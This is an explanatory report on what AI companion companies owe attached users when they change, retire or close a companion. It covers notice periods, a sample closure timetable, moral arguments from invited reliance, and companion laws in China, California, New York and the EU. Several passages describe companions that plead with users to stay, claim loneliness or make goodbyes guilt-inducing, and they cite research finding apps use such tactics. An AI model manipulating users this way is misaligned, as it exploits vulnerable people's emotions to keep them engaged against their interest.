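Anthropic made a firmer promise about preservation in November 2025, when it committed to keeping the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. In its developer documentation at that time, it also promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a released model.

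Notice gives users time to prepare, and continued access lets them keep talking to the model. Preserving the weights only means that the company could bring the model back one day; users can't talk to it while it is in storage, and the weights alone wouldn't restore the whole persona. Preservation may even make the loss more ambiguous, because it is easier to wait for a companion that the company could restore than for one it has destroyed. Companies would help attached users more by promising a minimum number of days' notice, applying that promise to the consumer app as well as to developers, and explaining whether the old model might ever return.

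### When a safety fix cannot wait

Giving users notice of a change can be dangerous when it delays the fix for something that is hurting people. Suppose a companion app with 2 million users has a fault that puts one user in 100,000 in serious danger each week. Two weeks' notice would expose about 40 people to that danger. A sudden fix might upset thousands of others, but most of them would recover, so the company should fix the fault immediately.

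The decision is harder when the fix removes something that people in crisis depend on. Character.AI decided that open-ended chat was unsuitable for minors but, as a compromise, let them continue for 27 days with a limit on chat time. Some teenagers may have come to harm in that period, while others may have avoided a crisis because they had time to prepare. No published figures show how either group fared.

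A company can often avoid the choice by making the urgent change as small as possible. If a companion has started encouraging self-harm, a filter can stop those replies within hours while leaving the persona, memory and chat history as they were. If the danger is limited to one feature or age group, the other features or users can have a normal transition. A small change won't be enough when the danger comes from the character itself, as when a warm companion agrees with a user's delusions.

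A company that releases a fix without warning can still explain it. Luka could have told Replika's users on the first day that it had removed a feature on purpose, that the companion had not rejected anyone, and when they would next hear from the company. A company should also have support staff ready before it releases the fix.

Companies may be tempted to call an unpopular change urgent to avoid giving notice. As a safeguard, they could record the danger and their reasons for acting without notice, then publish a summary when it is safe to do so.

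### A timetable for a planned closure

Suppose the company behind Rosa, the widower's companion, decides to close the app on 30 June. The timetable below gives users 90 days' notice, close to what Doubao gave. The 90 days is a judgement, because no study identifies the best notice period.

| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| February | Tests the closing messages on volunteers and sets aside enough money to run the service and support users until September |
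| 1 April | Announces the date in the app and by email, opens the export and support line, and stops new sign-ups, renewals, streaks and unprompted messages |
| 1 May | Opens transfers to other services, with a trial conversation before users commit |
| 1 June | Offers a daily time limit that falls each week to anyone who wants one |
| 16 June | Sends a final reminder and offers an optional farewell |
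| 30 June | Ends all conversations but leaves the history readable |
| 31 July | Closes the export and deletes chats, memories and personas |
| 30 September | Confirms that it has also erased the backups, and closes the support line |

Between April and June, the company should leave Rosa's model and instructions alone unless it finds a safety problem. Changing them could make the widower lose the Rosa he knows weeks before he expects to. The announcement should come from the app, so that Rosa doesn't seem to be leaving him.

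In May, he might try Rosa on another service, find that it no longer jokes about the tenors, and decide not to move. He can still save the conversations about Anna, and the extra month in July gives him time if he can't face reading them before the closure. The student who has tried several times to cut down might choose the falling time limit in June. After he leaves, the company should not send him offers for its other chatbots.

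If a buyer appears in May, the company should tell users immediately and ask each one whether to transfer their account, because people who have started to say goodbye may not want the companion back. If no buyer appears, it should keep the 30 June closing date, since repeated extensions would lead users to expect another. It could also survey consenting users before and after the closure to gather some of the missing evidence on whether notice, tapering and farewells help.

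Such an ending costs money that a failing company may not have. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy. At that rate, three more months would cost $24 million to $27 million, about as much as the $24.7 million in cash its buyer has offered. Companion companies should therefore set money aside for a closure while they are still solvent. A company that hasn't done so in time can at least let users keep reading and exporting their old conversations, because storing those costs far less than generating new ones.

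## What companies owe attached users, in ethics and in law

The 90-day timetable for closing Rosa would cost her company money and staff time. Whether users have a right to anything like it, or can only hope for it, depends mainly on this argument:

1. The company invited people to rely on the companion.
2. Withdrawing it suddenly will foreseeably hurt some of them.
3. The company can reduce that hurt at modest cost.
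4. Anyone who leads others to rely on them should take reasonable steps to prevent the losses that follow when they stop.
5. So the company owes its users notice and help, though not service for ever.

The moral argument rests on the principle about reliance. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended a similar principle in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argued that if I lead you to expect something, on purpose or through carelessness, I must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss you would suffer if I let you down. A timely warning is often enough, so the argument supports giving users notice rather than providing the service permanently.

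Under a similar rule, a doctor may stop treating a patient but should first give the patient time to find another doctor. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor accepts a professional duty to each patient, while a chatbot company may not know which users depend on it.

### The invitation and the small print

*Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, quotes the companies' advertising. Replika's website promises a companion that is "Always here to listen and talk. Always on your side." A company that advertises a companion this way should expect people to rely on it.

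General assistants are a harder case, because most people come to them for help with a task. But Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT should "act like a friend" for users who want it to. OpenAI's duties become more like Replika's as it makes ChatGPT act more like a friend.

A company has a duty to warn users before it changes or ends a product, even if its terms of service allow it to do so. Similarly, a landlord who has the right to end a tenancy still has to tell the tenant when it will end. The terms do matter, since nobody can reasonably expect lifelong service from a monthly subscription that rules it out. But small print is less clear to users when the home page says "always". A company that wants users to plan for change can tell them at sign-up, in plain language, how long it expects to keep the current model.

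Another objection is that the bond rests on an illusion, since the companion never cared about anyone. Even if that is true, the argument is about harm to the user, and Soulmate's users grieved even though they knew their companions weren't people. A company that has spent years encouraging users to believe their companions love them can't then cite that mistaken belief as a reason to owe them nothing. The objection does affect what kind of help is appropriate, since a farewell in which the companion begs to live, for example, would exploit the illusion again.

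### Foreseeable hurt and the cost of preventing it

Replika had reason to expect trouble, because its own research showed that heavy users tended to have serious difficulties, including bipolar disorder, terminal illness and divorce, according to a Harvard case study cited by Claypool. When the company considered becoming a mental health app, its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, spoke of the "health and PR risks of catering to people on the edge". Since the protests over Replika and GPT-4o, no other company can plausibly claim that it could not have known about the risks.

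The objection that continued access prolongs harm is harder to answer. Chen, whose companion was a copy of her ex-boyfriend, might have been better off if Doubao had closed it sooner. This is a reason to avoid long extensions, but it doesn't justify withholding notice, because a user who wants to stop can do so on the day of the announcement.

The objection is stronger against bringing a companion back. Claypool criticises Replika for restoring erotic roleplay, which he sees as removing a safety feature and exploiting dependent users. But De Freitas and colleagues' experiment suggests that being able to go back makes the loss easier to bear. Both may be right, since a return can ease grief now and keep someone dependent later. Restoring the old companion for a stated period would be a reasonable compromise.

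Giving users notice and an export of their data costs a solvent company little. An insolvent company may be unable to afford even that, and it has no duty to do what it can't. But it is still to blame if it could have set money aside earlier and didn't. European law requires firms that sell package holidays to hold insurance or another guarantee, so that customers get refunds and a journey home if the firm collapses. A law on AI companions could similarly require companies to maintain a fund large enough to keep old conversations readable for a few months.

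### Choice, shared history and the duty not to create dependency

Some #Keep4o protesters argued from personal autonomy. Lai quotes one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and called this a basic right. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because my freedom to choose my friends doesn't oblige anyone to be my friend, let alone to keep an expensive model running. A weaker claim is more convincing, that a company that respects people's autonomy will warn them of changes, explain its reasons truthfully and let them choose among whatever options remain, since people can't run their own lives if they don't know what is about to change.

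Respect for autonomy is also a reason not to take a companion away from competent adults for their own good, but it is a weaker reason when the product has impaired their ability to choose. The student who has repeatedly tried to cut down is hardly exercising his freedom when he opens the app at four in the morning, and he might welcome help stopping.

The company's role complicates any appeal to a user's free choice. Cheong (2026) points out in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* that the company is in effect a third party to the relationship. A user may have chosen the companion freely without choosing any of the company's later interventions.

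The argument from shared history starts with the work users put in. In a long exchange, the user wrote about half the messages, and the rest are replies to them. That work gives the user a strong claim to a copy of the text and a fair claim to take it elsewhere, though these claims have limits because the text may contain other people's secrets. It gives the user no claim to the model, which the company made and many other people use, even though much of what a user misses may come from the model.

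If the history belongs partly to the user, who else can read it matters. Cheong imagines a novelist, Brad, whose AI companion has stored 28 years of his private conversations. When relatives sue for custody of Brad's adopted son, their lawyers demand the records. Cheong opposes legal marriage between people and AI, but argues that the law should protect such records because they are so sensitive, whether or not it recognizes the relationship.

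The most demanding argument is that a company should not create a dependency at all. Notice and help only make the withdrawal easier, so a company could provide both and still have wronged a person it had spent a year making dependent. Claypool objects to companies designing companions to be as engaging as possible and toning them down only after people come to harm. He argues that companies that do this owe users "offramps" that take account of their vulnerability.

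No company could prevent all dependency, because a companion that steadies a widower might keep a student awake, and nobody can reliably predict how it will affect a given user. A narrower duty is workable. Companies can leave out features that foster dependency and do little else for users, such as messages that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye or claim that the companion is lonely. They can also measure whether users have trouble stopping, and act on what they find.

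### Restricting companions or leaving adults to choose

Public Citizen wants much tighter limits. Its researcher Claypool calls AI companions "unsafe and defective" as substitutes for human relationships, especially for children. He argues that they lead people to believe there is a mind behind the words, and that users can never close the gap between their own lives and a companion's, however much they long to. He links this frustrated longing to four suicides. He worries even when companions relieve loneliness, because loneliness prompts people to look for human company.

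He suggests limiting companions to adults, imposing time limits and requiring labels that warn of the risks. Public Citizen's model state law would stop chatbots from showing minors human-like features, such as claiming emotions, nudging a user to come back for companionship or offering more intimacy for payment. A young user or a parent could sue for $100 to $750 per incident, or for actual damages if higher.

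Parts of this case go beyond the evidence. The MIT and OpenAI trial found only a correlation between relying on companions and loneliness, though Claypool takes it to suggest that such reliance can make loneliness worse. He is right that nobody has shown lasting benefits, but there is also little good evidence that ordinary adult use causes lasting harm.

Altman has responded to proposed restrictions by saying that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". Claypool replies that Altman wants to treat them like guinea pigs. Altman has a commercial interest, but people without one also defend AI companions. Li, the postgraduate whose Doubao companion was a video game character, told Sixth Tone that the companion had pulled her out of a "spiral of self-doubt". Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told the same outlet that she would prefer better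 regulation to outright bans, with ways for users to mourn, save their memories and move their characters.

The disagreement about adults is narrower than the rhetoric suggests. Claypool's proposals would leave adults mostly free to use companions, and respecting their choices is no reason to defend replies that make it harder to leave. For adults, the evidence better supports regulating particular features than banning the whole product. Banning romantic companions for minors is easier to justify, because minors may be at greater risk.

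Public Citizen also acknowledges, in a note to lawmakers at the end of its model law, that children may be at risk if restrictions take away a chatbot overnight. It recommends giving companies time to wind down existing use without letting new users start.

### Companion laws in four jurisdictions

None of the rules below gives an adult a right to keep a companion. They differ greatly in what else they give.

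| | China | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Systems that simulate a relationship using memory and personal conversation | No companion law, but general rules on AI, data and consumer contracts |
| Notice that it is AI | Everyone | Known minors, and adults whom the chatbot might mislead | Everyone, at the start and every three hours | Everyone, unless it is obvious |
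| Break reminders | Everyone, every two hours | Known minors, every three hours | None | None |
| Dependency | Bans inducing it in some circumstances | No rule | No rule | Bans some manipulation that causes significant harm |
| Changes, closure and export | Notice of closure, and a right to copy and delete chats | No rule in the companion law | No rule in the companion law | Notice of harmful changes, and a right to copies |
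| Enforcement | Fines up to 200,000 yuan, and orders to stop the service | Lawsuits by injured people | State attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Fines up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned AI practices |

China's rules address dependency most directly. They ban catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), and Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The "and" suggests that all three must occur, so an attachment that leaves someone's friendships intact may be lawful. News reports describe a broader ban, on services that "induce emotional dependence" or harm real-life relationships. A separate article forbids companies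 to make dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Alibaba and ByteDance may have dropped their companion features because it seemed safer than waiting to see how officials would interpret these phrases.

The rules exempt customer service, work assistants and education unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins think the rules probably don't apply to providers based abroad. The rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. Companies must show an extra, prominent notice to anyone who seems too dependent. The full text requires the two-hour reminder for all users, though Latham & Watkins' summary links it to those who seem too dependent.

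When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This rule appears to outlaw the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found American apps using when users say goodbye.

A company that closes a service must tell users in advance, or promptly announce the closure if it can't, but the rules set no minimum notice period. The fines are small for a large company, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious breaches and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. The power to order a service to stop is a greater threat, but such an order would cut off the attached users the rules are meant to protect.

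In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for defining key terms poorly and for using too simple a standard to identify vulnerable people. The rules give special protection to minors and the elderly, but 董 and 汪 would also consider mental condition, which could protect a severely depressed man of 35.

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), contains nothing on dependency. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version addressed it by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The bill still included this duty in July 2025, when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer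 Protection Committee recorded support from child psychiatrists and opposition from technology trade groups. The legislature removed the duty before passing the bill.

The remaining provisions mostly concern minors and suicide. Every companion service must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, companies must report the number of these referrals each year. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This doesn't cover an adult who grieves after an update, because the update doesn't breach any of the provisions.

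Shi and colleagues argue that SB 243 focuses on harm within a single conversation, whereas reliance on AI builds up over months. They want the law to cover general assistants explicitly and to require companies to warn new users that AI may change whom they turn to for support. Companies would also have to tell users when a conversation about a task has become emotional.

New York's AI companion law covers both adults and minors. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), in force since 5 November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. The law defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and sustaining a dialogue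 on personal matters. A chatbot that remembers users but never asks about feelings unprompted might therefore fall outside the law, which gives companies a reason to drop such questions.

Both state laws may face a federal challenge. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to contest state AI laws in court, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The order lacks the force of an act of Congress, so the state laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

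### What general EU law adds

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A companion that pleads with users not to log off might be banned if the consequences were serious. Ordinary warmth probably would not be, and loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities.

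Cheong notes that the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk. But the Act defines the term as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so a companion that detects sadness in typed words falls outside the category.

For attached users, the EU's 2019 directive on digital content may matter more. Under the directive, a company may make changes beyond those needed to keep a continuing digital service working as promised only if the contract gives a valid reason and the changes cost the consumer nothing. If a change makes the service noticeably worse, the company must explain it reasonably far in advance, and the consumer can leave free of charge within 30 days. The directive also covers many services provided in exchange for personal data instead of money.

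The right to leave is a poor remedy for someone who wants the old companion back. However, that right doesn't apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unchanged version at no extra cost, which gives companies a reason to offer version pinning. As written, the directive would have applied to European subscribers when Luka removed erotic roleplay, although Luka might have cited the Italian order as its reason for the change.

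The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people obtain a copy of their data and, in many cases, have it erased. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million for breaching the GDPR, finding that the company had no proper legal basis for processing users' data and no effective age checks. The findings did not concern the distress of users who lost their companions.

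### Liability for psychological harm

EU countries must apply new product liability rules to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The rules treat software as a product and cover medically recognised damage to psychological health. Grief alone would rarely meet that standard, but a depressive illness might, if the user could show that a defect caused it. Cheong argues that product liability would give companies a financial reason to design against dependency.

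American courts have begun to consider similar claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a lawsuit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that early stage to hold that its output was protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury decided the case.

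That ruling helps people who say a companion's design harmed them more than people who say its removal harmed them. The second group would have to show that the company owed them a duty when it withdrew the product. The argument from invited reliance could support such a duty, but a moral reason to give notice does not automatically create a right to damages.

### Selling intimate conversations in bankruptcy

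When a companion company goes bankrupt, it can sell its users' conversations to pay creditors. American bankruptcy law limits such sales mainly by holding the company to its own privacy policy. If the policy promised not to pass personal information to outsiders, the company must either make a sale that is consistent with the promise or seek the court's approval after an independent consumer privacy ombudsman has joined the case. The ombudsman can advise on what customers stand to lose and how to protect them. The court can then approve the sale unless someone shows that it would break another law.

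Congress added these rules in 2005, five years after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell customer details it had promised never to share.

The rules protect companion users poorly. Many privacy policies allow a transfer if the business is sold, so the sale does not violate them and the law does not automatically require an ombudsman. The legal definition of personal information mainly covers details that identify a person or help someone contact them, such as a name or an email address, and has no category for intimate content. A company might therefore argue that the widower's conversations about Anna lose protection once it removes his name, even though a year of them could easily identify him.

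The closest precedent is the sale of 23andMe, a genetic testing company that filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. An ombudsman examined the sale, and many states objected to it. The winning bidder, a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, promised to follow the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. The judge approved the sale that June. Customers who distrusted the buyer could delete their data and lose little, but a companion user who does the same may destroy the relationship they hoped to keep, a problem the Character.AI sale raises.

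Attached users also have little standing as creditors in a bankruptcy. Someone who paid for a year in advance can claim the value of the unused months, and up to $3,800 of that claim ranks ahead of ordinary unsecured debts. Users cannot claim any value for the companion itself.

China's rules, by contrast, forbid companies to give users' conversations to third parties unless users clearly agree or another law allows it. American law could likewise let companion records go to a buyer only when the user opts in. That would lower the price, because some users would refuse and others would never answer. But those users confided in a companion without choosing the company that would bid the most for the transcripts.

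### A warm persona that makes a minority dependent

Suppose a companion app has a million adult users who talk to Ivy, a warm persona. A six-month randomised trial finds that 6 percent of people who talk to Ivy develop a harmful dependency, compared with 4 percent of those who talk to a plainer persona. If the same rates hold across the app, Ivy causes about 20,000 more cases than the plainer persona would. Most of the other 940,000 users enjoy Ivy and come to no harm.

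The company has seen the trial, so it can't leave Ivy as she is and say it did not know the risk. If it deletes her overnight, it will hurt many people who were doing well, and perhaps hurt the dependent users most. It should immediately stop offering Ivy to new users, since they have no bond to lose. For existing users, it should remove any pleas to stay and claims of loneliness, explain the change in a message from the app, and leave Ivy's name, memories and humour unchanged.

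The company should also tell every user what the trial found, because it can't reliably identify the 60,000 who are dependent. It could offer a less affectionate setting, a daily limit and help with leaving. The student might choose the limit, while the widower might reasonably decide to carry on as before. Letting him do so respects his choice as an adult, but only if he has seen the figures. The company should then repeat the trial with the revised Ivy. If she still makes more people dependent than the plainer persona, the company should retire her with several months' notice.

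In China, the trial would be evidence that Ivy induces dependence. The company might still argue that she does not cater excessively to users or damage their relationships. It would also have to warn users who showed signs of dependence. The duty to announce a closure might not cover Ivy's retirement, because the app would continue.

In the EU, the company would have to give notice before making Ivy noticeably worse, and let users leave free of charge unless they could keep the old version. Keeping the old version would be a poor solution here because that version causes the extra cases. If Ivy had pleaded with users to stay, the company would also need to consider the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

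The companion laws of New York and California would not require the company to disclose the result or act on it. But a lawyer could use the trial in a lawsuit to show that the company knew its design was hurting people, so the company would have been legally safer if it had never run the trial. A duty to test for dependency and publish the results would remove the advantage of not testing. China comes closest to imposing such a duty. It requires safety assessments from services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, but these assessments cover how long people use a companion and not whether they can stop.
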